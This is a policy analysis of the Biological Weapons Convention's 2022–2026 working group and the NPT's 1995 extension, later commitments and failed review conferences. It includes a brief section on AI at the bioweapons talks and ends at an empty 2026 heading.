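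The convention is also short of money. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put its annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Members share the costs according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget, and the UN will not hold a meeting until it has the money. Late payments caused enough trouble that members created a reserve fund in 2018 to cover costs until the money arrives. The 2022 conference decided that the fund should prioritize the unit's staff contracts.

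The October 2025 draft report of the BWC Working Group proposes a five-year budget, with a 5 per cent margin for unexpected costs and a reserve large enough to cover a full year. It also proposes that the support unit continue "unless decided otherwise by States Parties". At present one state could shut the unit down by blocking the renewal of its mandate, which this change would prevent. Members could make the change without amending the treaty, and it might protect the unit more than an additional post would.

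### What members wanted in 2011 and 2016

At the 2011 review conference, many governments wanted the yearly meetings to have the power to make decisions, and some wanted working groups on particular subjects and a larger support unit. The conference approved neither the decision-making power nor the extra staff. It did make scientific developments, cooperation and national laws fixed items on the yearly agenda, so members no longer had to wait five years to discuss new science.

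At the 2016 review conference, governments again asked for much the same things, including a proper system for reviewing science. Iran insisted on returning to negotiations on a binding protocol, and the conference ended without agreeing on a programme of work. It renewed the support unit for five years and left the programme for the next yearly meeting to settle.

That meeting, in December 2017, agreed on a programme for 2018 to 2020 with five expert meetings each year. The meetings produced plenty of discussion, but the 2022 conference regretted that members had reached no consensus on any results from them. The handover from 2016 to 2017 still set a useful precedent, because it saved members from losing five years after a conference had failed to agree. Some delegates now want to write a similar fallback into the rules for new bodies.

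### The working group created in 2022

The ninth review conference met in November and December 2022, a year late because of the pandemic and only weeks after the Security Council had voted down Russia's proposal to investigate Ukrainian laboratories. As in 2002, delegates could not agree on an article-by-article review of the treaty. On the last day they dropped the review and adopted only the decisions about future work. Because the final document is customarily divided into these two parts, they could save the more useful one.

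The main decision was to set up a working group open to all members. Its task is to recommend measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", on seven subjects:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for victims of an attack, and preparation for one, under Article VII
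- organisation, institutions and finance

The conference gave the group 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. It also decided in principle to develop two new bodies, one to advise members on science and one to support cooperation, and asked the group to recommend how to set them up.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said that it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock". It did put verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001, but like the 1991 conference, it set up a group to discuss the problem without agreeing on a solution.

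### The two proposed bodies

The October 2025 draft contains a detailed plan for each body. Delegates have changed some details since, but the basic structure remains.

| | Scientific advice | Cooperation and assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | Review Group, to which each member can nominate one expert | Advisory Group, which is the yearly meeting sitting for up to a day |
| Smaller group | Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts | Steering Group of 20 member states |
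| Other parts | Temporary groups of up to 15 people on specific questions | A fund for projects |
| Money | Mainly members' regular contributions | Voluntary donations, with regular contributions paying for a yearly steering meeting |
| Method of decision | Consensus, with minority views recorded | Consensus |
| Future | Next review conference decides whether to renew | Next review conference decides whether to renew |

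The scientific body would help members with the review of new science that Article XII requires, since they have no permanent group to tell them what has changed. Under the draft, the review conference would choose broad themes, and the yearly meeting could add specific questions within them. The larger group would survey the subject and pass its findings to the smaller one, which would write conclusions and recommendations. The body could not decide policy.

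The plan depends heavily on agreement among experts who owe their places to governments. Members describe the experts as independent, and the draft requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, but in August 2026 delegates could not say what should happen if an expert failed to do so. Allowing minority views should at least prevent one expert from suppressing a finding, and it makes sense for science, where a report that records disagreement can still be useful.

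Many developing countries care at least as much about the cooperation body. It would match requests for training, equipment and laboratory support with offers, and pay for some projects from the fund. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, reports that some delegates insist on giving the two bodies equal prominence. Delegates have reordered paragraphs to make the two plans match. Linking the bodies sustains support for the deal, but it also means that a dispute over one can delay the other.

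One such dispute has been over money for the fund. In August 2026, India recalled that the fund was originally to be financed from members' regular contributions, and that delegates had moved to voluntary donations for the sake of consensus. The United States then objected to accepting money from donors that are not states parties. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not.

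Delegates also disagree about whether the yearly meeting should oversee the new bodies and take decisions between reviews, or whether only the review conference should have those powers. The choice would matter most after a failed conference. If only a review conference can appoint experts or choose themes, one state could leave the scientific body idle for five years by blocking agreement there. Some members argue that multilateral work depends on consensus, while others object that consensus gives each state a veto, and both groups would have to agree before the rule could change.

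### Where members stand on verification

Members agree that the 2027 review conference should set up another open-ended group to work on compliance and verification. Under the October 2025 draft, the group would consider inspections and checks from a distance, compulsory declarations, rapid investigations of suspected violations, and whether the convention needs its own organisation. It would meet for about 20 days a year and report to the following review conference, due in 2032.

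The wording about legal force has been harder to settle. Some delegations argue that verification cannot be effective unless it is legally binding. Others would combine a binding core with voluntary measures. The United States raised questions in August 2026 about the term "legally-binding", although the 2022 conference had agreed on the cautious phrase "possible legally-binding measures". A Dutch diplomat who consulted delegations in February concluded that the original wording was still the best basis for agreement.

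Members also disagree over what to verify. In February the United States proposed limiting the work to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many others wanted a wider scope. Some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as the ban on helping anyone else obtain the weapons. Another group wanted to include Article X, so that members could examine whether richer countries were sharing technology as promised. India asked that any system treat all members equally.

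In August delegates found a compromise based on the language of Article I, and by the end of the session they had agreed on almost all the points in this part of the text. This agreement covers what to discuss, which is easier to settle than inspections. The old American objection about the limits of inspection also still applies, because it is no easier to tell what a laboratory is for now than it was in 2001.

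### A yearly meeting that ended on its first day

The annual meeting in December 2025 was scheduled for three days. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) set aside time for a general debate, the budget, membership and the support unit's annual report. Delegates adopted the agenda on the first morning but could not agree on the programme of work or the rules of procedure. They approved the dates for 2026 and closed the meeting the same day.

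The BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists 119 delegations and 44 working papers but records no debate on any of the papers. The chair drew delegates' attention to three reports, on membership, finance and the support unit. Members failed to adopt the rules of procedure from the 2022 review conference, which the working group had been using since 2023. The draft report does not identify who objected. In one recurring dispute, Russia has challenged the right of observers, such as the European Union and UN agencies, to address meetings.

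Delegates used the two spare days to continue work on the working group's text. But new bodies that relied on the yearly meeting for money and instructions would be poorly served by one that cannot adopt its own programme. Both camps in the dispute over powers can use this as an argument, because the meeting needs more authority to be useful, but a single state can already stop it from doing its ordinary work.

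### Artificial intelligence at the talks

Delegates mostly discuss AI in speeches and at side events held before or between the formal sessions. The science section of the October 2025 draft refers to "emerging and converging technologies" but does not name AI.

Some governments see AI as a tool for the treaty. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. At the August 2026 session, the United States and Germany held an event on practical uses of AI in carrying out the convention. According to UNODA's description of the event, the larger possibilities are further off and would have to wait for more mature models and better data.

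At another event, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory briefed delegates on the capabilities of current AI systems that are relevant to biological weapons. The organisers, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, said that advanced AI was beginning to reduce the practical knowledge and planning skill needed for misuse. There was also a simulation of an outbreak involving AI, designed for diplomats without technical training.

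These events inform members, but they depend on someone organising them and on who accepts the invitation. The proposed scientific body could examine the same evidence every year and send its findings to all members. Such a body is probably the most direct way the present negotiations could affect how the convention deals with AI.

### The text after August 2026 and the last session

The working group missed its preferred deadline of 2025, so members added a session in February 2026. The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, colour-coded the text to track progress. Green marks text that delegates have provisionally accepted in a formal meeting, and yellow marks text they have accepted only in informal talks.

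| Date | Share of the draft | Colours counted |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 session | about 50% | Green |
| Start of February 2026 session | about 60% | Green and yellow |
| End of February 2026 session | 75% | Green and yellow |
| End of August 2026 session | 93.5% | Green and yellow |

The first figure comes from CBW Events (2025) and the others from its reports on the 2026 sessions. They give a fair idea of how much drafting is left, but not of how difficult it will be, because one sentence about voting can matter more than ten pages on how to nominate experts. Delegations can also reopen yellow text. On the first day in August, they reopened several paragraphs that they had already accepted informally, and Meyer sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious".

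The pace improved later that week. Meyer divided the remaining disputes among small groups, each led by one or two countries. Delegates agreed that the scientific body would report every year and compile its reports for each review conference. They also settled how to replace members of its smaller committee and completed the section on confidence-building measures. Some small delegations had only one person available and could not follow all the groups at once.

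The hardest remaining subjects were the role of consensus, the powers of the yearly meeting, the cooperation fund, and export controls. The argument over exports is older than the 2001 protocol. Some importing countries want a way to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment or materials, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might help someone make a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out these controls as deeply contested after the August session.

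Most delegations supported the general direction of the draft. CBW Events reported that Iran and Russia had objected to it in recent sessions, and that a week before the August session their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the convention. The United States has also objected to particular passages.

The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and delegates had five days to complete the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 review conference could act "without delay", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He reminded them that the convention still had no permanent scientific body, dedicated system for cooperation or means of verifying compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported.

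Even a complete report would only contain recommendations, which the 2027 conference would still have to adopt, again by consensus in practice, and fund. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, a briefing note for the scientists' organisation Pugwash (Espona, Roul and colleagues, 2026), says a stronger treaty would need an institution, a verification regime and a way to review new science. The draft comes closest to providing the scientific review.

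Bencini warned in August that if the group fails, members could be back where they were in 2021. Guthrie doubts that many governments would then pay for another four years of talks. Individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would work better. Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 the obvious choice because it would cover investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice they need. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so members would not have to balance two new bodies, but developing countries would lose their main reason to support the package.

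### How long each step has taken

| Step | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of verification | Mandate, September 1991 | Experts' report, September 1993 | 2 years |
| Decision to negotiate | Experts' report, September 1993 | Ad Hoc Group created, September 1994 | 1 year |
| Verification protocol | Mandate, September 1994 | American rejection, July 2001 | Almost 7 years, without a protocol |
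| Yearly meetings | Conference suspended, December 2001 | Programme agreed, November 2002 | 11 months |
| Support unit | Decision, December 2006 | Unit at work, August 2007 | 8 months |
| Programme after the 2016 conference | Conference ends, November 2016 | Programme agreed, December 2017 | 13 months |
| Working group's recommendations | Mandate, December 2022 | Last session, December 2026 | 4 years |
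| Scientific and cooperation bodies | Decision in principle, December 2022 | Possible creation in 2027 | About 5 years |

Members have arranged studies, meetings and a small office fairly quickly, but proposals that would give someone the power to inspect, spend or decide have taken far longer. The five-year gap between reviews explains only part of the delay. The Ad Hoc Group could meet several times a year and still failed, because governments wanted different things.

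People also leave during long negotiations. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations taught diplomats how scientific advice works in practice. By February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still taking part, and Guthrie noticed the lack of experience in what delegates said. The working group has also had two chairs.

A majority of members could still call a special conference, as in 1994, to consider the working group's report before the regular review. In August Meyer suggested that the group may have to find ways for the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect at once, so that members would not begin another process and wait until 2032 for its results. Under the draft, governments would still wait until 2032 for the next group's recommendations on verification, 41 years after the 1991 conference asked VEREX to study the subject.

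## Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: the 1995 extension and the commitments that followed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) could keep their weapons for the time being. All the others promised never to acquire any and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, they were to get access to civil nuclear technology, and every member undertook in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty now has 186 non-nuclear members, according to *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), a paper from the German research institute SWP. Article VI has no timetable, and non-nuclear states have used review conferences to ask for one.

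### Why the treaty began with 25 years

The first American and Soviet drafts of the treaty, from 1965 and 1967 respectively, had no time limit. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* traces the limit mainly to America's European allies. West German officials feared that the treaty would keep their industry from modern technology. Neutral Switzerland thought a permanent commitment "hardly conceivable" in such an unpredictable field. The Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, compared such a commitment to an iron corset that might burst as history changed.

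American officials had hoped that a review clause would satisfy these governments. In a background paper of February 1967, they noted that non-nuclear states could use the review after five years to ask the nuclear powers whether the treaty was leading to disarmament. The allies wanted more. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew itself, with a right to leave at the end of each term on six months' notice. The Soviet Union refused to make leaving so easy, and West Germany would have preferred a term of five to ten years. The negotiators settled on 25. Mohammed Shaker, who later presided over the 1985 review, thought they chose that number because the nuclear age was then barely 25 years old.

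Article X.2 required a conference, 25 years after the treaty took effect, to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all the parties. Some developing countries argued that the treaty would expire in 1995. Graham disputed this in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, citing the treaty's text and negotiating history. He later led the American campaign for permanent extension.

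### The package of May 1995

The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, with 175 states parties attending and Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka as president. By then the European allies had dropped their objections to a permanent treaty. Opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, whose members feared that the nuclear powers would keep their arsenals for ever. Some favoured a rolling extension, in which each new period would either need a majority's approval (the "green light" version) or begin automatically unless a majority stopped it (the "red light" version). Another idea was to make extension conditional on disarmament.

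Canada submitted a one-line decision to extend the treaty indefinitely. It had 103 sponsors, later 111, which was well over half of the parties. Indonesia proposed extending the treaty for rolling periods of 25 years and ended with 14 sponsors. Mexico wanted to combine indefinite extension with a list of disarmament measures. Canada's side could have won a vote, but most delegations thought a treaty of this importance should not continue over the objections of a large minority. Delegations even disagreed about whether a vote should be secret, and they adopted their rules of procedure only on 10 May, the day before the decision.

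Dhanapala put together three decisions, which members adopted without a vote on 11 May, along with a resolution. The texts are in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1995).

| Part | What members agreed | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | A review every five years, with preparatory sessions that discuss substance as well as procedure | South Africa and Indonesia |
| Decision 2 | Twenty principles and objectives, including a test-ban treaty by 1996, early talks on banning the production of nuclear explosive material, and stronger inspections | South Africa and Indonesia, for the disarmament items |
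| Decision 3 | The treaty continues indefinitely | The United States, Russia, the European allies and most other members |
| Resolution | A call for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Egypt and other Arab states |

Indonesia and South Africa insisted on linking the parts (Kimball and Rydell, *The NPT in 1995*, 2020). Christopher Westdal, a Canadian ambassador, called the aim "permanence with accountability". South Africa, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, had special standing because it had dismantled its own nuclear weapons. Many accounts attribute its support for permanent extension to American pressure. Onderco and Van Wyk argue in *Birth of a norm champion* that these accounts overstate the pressure and neglect debates within South Africa.

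The nuclear powers also gained from decision 2. Members agreed that anyone supplying nuclear material or equipment to a non-nuclear state under a new arrangement should require that state to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities. They also supported improving inspectors' ability to find secret plants.

The Arab states also wanted something in return for supporting the extension. Israel was outside the treaty and widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and fourteen Arab governments submitted a draft resolution on the Middle East. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom offered a replacement that called on all states in the region to join the treaty "without exception" but did not name Israel. Delegates received it that morning, in English only. Dhanapala read out a final wording change and asked them to waive the usual 24 hours' notice, according to the United Nations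 verbatim record (1995). The Arab sponsors then stopped pursuing their own draft.

In Decision 3, members said only that "a majority exists" for making the treaty permanent, not that they all favoured it. A government that had argued for a fixed term could accept this as a fact without changing its position.

The following day the conference failed to agree on a declaration about how the treaty had worked over the previous five years, which is the ordinary task of a review conference. Article X.2 gave the conference the power to extend the treaty and made that decision legally binding, but the other decisions and the resolution had no such basis in the treaty. The nuclear powers received their main benefit immediately and permanently, while the other states received mostly promises of later action.

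### Koremenos on why states set time limits

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, used the treaty as her case study for a theory of how long agreements should last. In her account, governments may know when they sign that cooperation will bring benefits, but not who will get most of them. A time limit lets them try the agreement and correct the division of benefits later.

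In the simplest form of Koremenos's model, two states share a known total gain, *g*. Leaving aside what each would have had anyway, their results in one period are:

- State 1: *m* + *e* + *u*₁
- State 2: *g* − (*m* + *e*) + *u*₂

Here *m* is the share that state 1 expects, and *e* is the error in that expectation. The error stays the same for the life of the agreement, but nobody knows it at the start. The terms *u*₁ and *u*₂ are noise, meaning changes from period to period that have nothing to do with the agreement. A state sees only its total, but after several periods the noise tends to average out, and the state can estimate *e*.

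Suppose two countries put equal money into a research venture, each expecting half of a $25 billion profit, and one country's industry turns out to benefit far more. If the first agreement has an end date, the next one can require that country to pay a larger share. A permanent agreement would spare them a second negotiation but keep them paying equal shares even though the benefits were unequal.

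The model predicts that states should want a time limit more when they are less certain how an agreement will divide the benefits. It also predicts that a time limit is worth less in a noisier environment, because states can learn less from a trial. If they still choose a time limit, the trial should be longer. Once they have learned enough, they can make the agreement permanent.

Wider evidence supports the first prediction. In a random sample of 234 agreements, Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, found that those made under high uncertainty were more likely to have an end date. One set of coders judged the uncertainty and a separate set recorded the terms. She argues that a limit can also make a promise more believable, because states have less reason to break an agreement they can soon adjust. Coffee producers, for example, made a series of temporary agreements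 on export quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in 1962 to 30.8 per cent in 1983 as other producers grew.

The theory fits the start of the Non-Proliferation Treaty well. Caracciolo and the Swiss objected to permanence for almost exactly the reason in the model. A long trial period also made sense, since it is hard to tell whether a neighbour has stayed non-nuclear because of a treaty or for some other reason. By 1995 the Europeans had 25 years of experience and no longer wanted to limit the treaty's duration. That experience was only one cause of the change. Onderco also points to American military aid and security guarantees, which compensated the allies for giving up the option of nuclear weapons.

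Koremenos's model fits the 1995 bargain less well. It assumes that bargaining power stays constant and that the parties correct the division of benefits in the new agreement itself. By 1995 the Soviet Union no longer existed and the United States was far stronger than any rival, and the parties made the correction through political promises, leaving the treaty's text unchanged. The non-aligned countries also had a different complaint from the one in the model. They thought the nuclear powers had failed to do their part under Article VI, not that they themselves had guessed wrongly about an uncertain outcome. A new division of benefits does not help much if one side doubts that the other will deliver.

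### Leverage after the treaty became permanent

The approaching 1995 deadline seems to have prompted the nuclear powers to act. Negotiations on a test ban began in January 1994, and many non-nuclear states had high hopes for them, as Selezneva (2025) notes. On 11 April 1995, six days before the conference opened, the Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution on assurances to non-nuclear states. Kimball and Rydell think that American support for the test ban probably helped secure the extension. Non-nuclear states have had no comparable deadline since.

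How much they gave up depends on what they could otherwise have done. In the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025), a participant from a Russian research institute recalls that a fairly small group of opponents could have blocked any proposal. That was a reasonable fear while no option had a sure majority. By the time Canada's text had 111 sponsors, opponents could no longer prevent extension, though they could still make it look divisive. Article X.2 also didn't allow them to end the treaty at once.

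The same participant considered a single fixed term a "death sentence" because the treaty would have expired after 10 or 25 years. This objection does not apply to Indonesia's proposed rolling periods, which would have continued unless a majority decided otherwise. Under that plan, the nuclear powers would have faced another extension conference in 2020, which would have given them a reason to show results beforehand. But if diplomatic relations had been poor that year, the conference could have endangered the treaty.

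Members can still leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. Pretorius and Sauer have written about withdrawal as a way to press for disarmament, in an article cited in H-Diplo's *Roundtable 15-35* (2024). Leaving in protest would be awkward because it would invite suspicion that the government wanted a bomb. Non-nuclear states can more easily protest by refusing extra inspections or withholding their consent from a final document.

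The non-nuclear states were also still able to win new promises after the treaty became permanent. In 2000 and 2010, the nuclear powers accepted more detailed commitments on disarmament than they had in 1995. But both before and after 1995, the non-nuclear states have lacked a way to make the nuclear powers carry out their commitments.

### The thirteen steps of 2000

At the 2000 conference, the New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden) led the pressure on the nuclear powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) observed during the conference that all seven countries were on friendly terms with the United States. The treaty's members adopted by consensus a final document that included thirteen "practical steps" for carrying out Article VI.

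Ten years later, members repeated many of these steps in a longer plan. *The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson, 2015) tracks that plan until February 2015. It was written for Reaching Critical Will, a group that campaigns for disarmament, and the entries for 2015 below rely on its findings.

| Step | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bring the test-ban treaty into force early | Not in force |
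| 2 | No nuclear tests in the meantime | The five nuclear powers had stopped by 1996; North Korea tested from 2006 |
| 3 | Agree on a ban on producing nuclear explosive material within five years | Negotiations had not begun by 2015 |
| 4 | Set up a body on nuclear disarmament in the Conference on Disarmament | None by 2015 |
| 5 | Make reductions irreversible | Little progress by 2015 |
| 6 | An "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate all nuclear arsenals | Repeated in 2010, without a date |
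| 7 | Bring the START II arms treaty into force, negotiate START III, and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | START II never took effect; the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 |
| 8 | Complete a scheme for international checks on surplus American and Russian weapons material | Work ended in 2002 without the checks starting |
| 9 | Cut arsenals, reveal more about them, lower their readiness and rely on them less | Four of the five arsenals were shrinking in 2015, mostly through scrapping warheads already out of service |
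| 10 | Put surplus weapons material under international checks | Three of the five had declared some by 2015; inspectors had a limited role |
| 11 | Reaffirm general and complete disarmament as the final aim | A restatement, with nothing to carry out |
| 12 | Report regularly on disarmament | Some states report, without a common standard |
| 13 | Develop ways to verify disarmament | Joint research, including a British and Norwegian project |

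The undertaking to eliminate all nuclear arsenals was probably the most important addition. Article VI requires negotiations, so a nuclear power could have claimed that it only had to keep talking. Step 12, on reporting, was also new, and non-nuclear states could carry it out themselves. Reaching Critical Will records Chile among the states that reported to the 2010 conference.

### The 64 actions of 2010 and an independent tally

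The 2010 conference adopted a plan of 64 actions, with 22 on disarmament, 24 on non-proliferation and 18 on nuclear energy. Delegates had gone through the plan paragraph by paragraph, but not the document's backward-looking review, according to CNDP's *NPT Analysis of Outcome* (2017). They therefore adopted only the plan by consensus and left the president responsible for the review. No conference has agreed on anything similar since. In May 2026 Do Hung Viet, president of the latest conference, said that members had not produced a shared commitment in sixteen years, according to Völkerrechtsblog (2026).

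Members did not appoint anyone to check progress, so outside groups did. The James Martin Center produced one such assessment (CNS 2013), and Reaching Critical Will published four editions of its own. In the last edition, Gandenberger and colleagues used public sources and a few replies from governments to rate each action green, yellow or red. Green meant that states were making progress and carrying out the action, yellow meant that they had made some effort but more was needed, and red meant that there was no concrete progress.

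| Subject | Green | Yellow | Red | Share green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | 5 | 6 | 11 | 23% |
| Non-proliferation | 12 | 9 | 3 | 50% |
| Nuclear energy | 11 | 6 | 1 | 61% |
| All 64 actions | 28 | 21 | 15 | 44% |

These figures probably make the plan look more successful than it was. A green light did not mean that states had completed an action, and the non-proliferation actions mostly asked them to continue what they were already doing. Even some of the better results on disarmament came from easy tasks. Gandenberger and colleagues found that states were complying with actions 11 to 14, which included attending conferences on the test ban and speaking in its favour.

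The method also depends on judgement. The plan is full of verbs such as "encourage" and "facilitate", for which the team had no benchmark. Reaching Critical Will wanted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and may have been strict with governments that opposed one. Strictness is unlikely to explain the whole gap between disarmament and the other subjects, because several of the red lights concern events that anyone can check, such as whether negotiations on nuclear explosive material had opened.

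The most specific promise members made in 2010 was that all states of the Middle East should meet in 2012 to discuss a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In late 2012 the organisers postponed the meeting without setting a new date. Egypt walked out of a preparatory session the following spring, complaining that it was expected to honour its concessions while others ignored what they had agreed to. Setting a date had made it easy to tell whether members had kept the promise, but the conference could not compel Israel, which was not a party to the treaty, to attend.

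### The test ban, from 1995 to 2023

Members formally kept their promise of a test-ban treaty, but the treaty has fallen short of its purpose. In decision 2 of 1995, they called for negotiations to be completed no later than 1996. Negotiators met this deadline even though India had blocked consensus in Geneva, and all five nuclear powers signed the treaty in September 1996.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, including India, Pakistan and North Korea. In October 1999 the United States Senate voted against ratification. Seven months later, at the 2000 review conference in New York, the American delegation accepted the test-ban treaty's early entry into force as the first of the thirteen steps. In 2010 the nuclear powers went further and undertook to ratify it "with all expediency". By February 2015 the United States and China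 had still not ratified it. Both said they intended to, but gave no timetable. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

The test-ban treaty's preparatory commission built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected the North Korean tests. The 1995 conference deserves some credit for speeding up the treaty negotiations, which had already been under way for more than a year. Later conferences mostly repeated what earlier ones had said. Diplomats could finish a text by a deadline, but ratification depended on the US Senate and on governments outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the review conferences had no leverage over either.

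### Whether the nuclear powers are bound

Many non-nuclear governments believe they are owed what these texts promise. Their argument is strongest for 1995, when members adopted the parts together and expressly emphasised decisions 1 and 2 in the decision on extension. Du Preez, who served on the South African delegation, writes in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2021) that states made "solemn promises" to make the treaty permanent. The political scientist Scott Sagan applies the idea of good faith from contract law, and would judge American conduct under Article VI partly by what earlier conferences had led the other parties to expect. The nuclear powers confirmed part of this view when they agreed in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2010) that the Middle East resolution "remains valid" until members achieve its goals.

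Nuclear-armed governments have treated the same texts as statements of policy that depend on circumstances. In 2002 the administration of George W. Bush told other members that it no longer supported some of the thirteen steps. Before the 2015 conference, nuclear-armed states and some of their allies described the 2010 plan as a long-term roadmap that members should carry over into the next five years. The wording gives them some room to interpret the commitments this way. Under action 5, for instance, the nuclear powers are to speed up disarmament in a way that promotes stability and "undiminished and increased security", so a government can blame delay on a more dangerous world.

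That defence works for the vague promises but not for the precise ones. The United States left the missile defence treaty as that treaty's terms allowed, but only two years earlier it had agreed to preserve and strengthen it. Leaving broke a political promise, even if it did not breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The undertaking to eliminate nuclear arsenals has a better claim to legal effect, because it concerns the meaning of Article VI and all the parties present accepted it twice.

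No court has settled the question. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued the United Kingdom at the International Court of Justice over Article VI. Two years later the judges split eight to eight on whether the two countries had a legal dispute, and the court's president used his casting vote to end the case.

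## Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: conferences that ended without agreement

Six of the eleven NPT review conferences have ended without an agreed outcome, including the last three. The treaty's inspection system grew a good deal over the same decades, but mostly through decisions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### The record since 1975

| Year | Outcome | Main dispute | Who held out |
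|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration, with states' reservations attached | Disarmament | Nobody blocked |
| 1980 | No agreement | Disarmament, especially a test ban | Non-aligned countries against the nuclear powers |
| 1985 | Final declaration that records disagreement | Test ban | Nobody blocked |
| 1990 | No agreement | Test ban | Mexico, opposed mainly by the United States |
| 1995 | Treaty made permanent, with other decisions; no agreed review of the past | Disarmament | No single state |
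| 2000 | Full final document, including thirteen disarmament steps | Disarmament | Nobody blocked |
| 2005 | No agreement | Whether earlier promises still counted; whether disarmament or non-proliferation came first | Several, chiefly the United States, Egypt and Iran |
| 2010 | Plan of 64 actions; review of the past left to the president | Disarmament, Middle East | Nobody blocked |
| 2015 | No agreement | Conference on a Middle East zone | United States, United Kingdom, Canada |
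| 2022 | No agreement | Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant | Russia |
| 2026 | No agreement; president did not put the text forward | Iran's nuclear programme | United States and Iran |

The last column is the least certain, particularly for the early conferences, where large groups of states opposed one another. Wan (2015), in *Why NPT Review Conference Outcome Matters*, attributed the failures of 1980, 1990, 1995 and 2005 to the same issue, nuclear disarmament. The last three conferences broke down over disputes about particular regions.

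The number of successful conferences depends on how one classifies those of 1995 and 2010, when members agreed on future steps but not on a review of the past. The United Nations' *2015 Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* lists 2010 as having reached consensus. It lists 1995 as having failed to do so because members adopted no final declaration, even though the conference made the treaty permanent.

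Nick Arndt offers a more useful classification in UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*. He describes the consensus of 1995 and 2010 as partial, because members agreed about the future but not the past. He describes that of 1975 and 1985 as conditional, because governments attached reservations or had their disagreements written into the text. Only in 2000 did members agree on both the past and the future without such caveats. Agreement about the future matters more for judging whether a conference added anything, so 1995 and 2010 belong with the successes.

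The 2000 review conference ended in full agreement, but its results did not last. Some observers thought at the time that delegates had chosen wording vague enough for every side to claim victory.

Until 2010, members always recovered from a failure at the next conference. They have not done so since.

### 2015: a date for the Middle East conference

At the 2015 conference, Arab states wanted a firm date for the postponed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Under the final draft, the UN Secretary-General would have called the meeting by 1 March 2016, even if the region's governments had not agreed on an agenda.

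The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada refused. American officials called the deadline arbitrary and said all states in the region had to agree on the arrangements. Israel, whose participation mattered most, attended the review conference only as an observer and had no say in the decision. Because delegates treated the document as a single package, they also lost the texts on inspections, nuclear energy and disarmament.

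The Arab states later got their meeting through the UN General Assembly, where voting avoided the procedural obstacle. In 2018 the Assembly decided to have the Secretary-General convene a yearly conference on the zone. The conference had held six sessions by the end of 2025, according to Rauf (2026) in *The Bomb Wins Again*, but Israel has declined to take part.

### 2022: the occupied power plant

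The tenth conference met in August 2022, more than two years late because of the pandemic. Russian troops had seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, that March. On the last day of the conference, Russia objected to the final draft, which would have recorded members' grave concern about military activity around the plant and Ukraine's loss of control over it.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points out that no other state blocked the text. Many non-nuclear states thought the disarmament section was weak, but they were willing to let the text through.

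The conference's failure to reach agreement had little effect on the plant. IAEA inspectors arrived on 1 September, six days after the conference ended, and the agency then kept staff on site. It already had the experts and the authority to negotiate access, so it did not need the conference to agree on a document.

In 2022, members also agreed, separately from the failed document, to set up a working group on how to improve the review process. The group met in 2023 but could not agree on recommendations.

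### 2026: four weeks and paragraph 15

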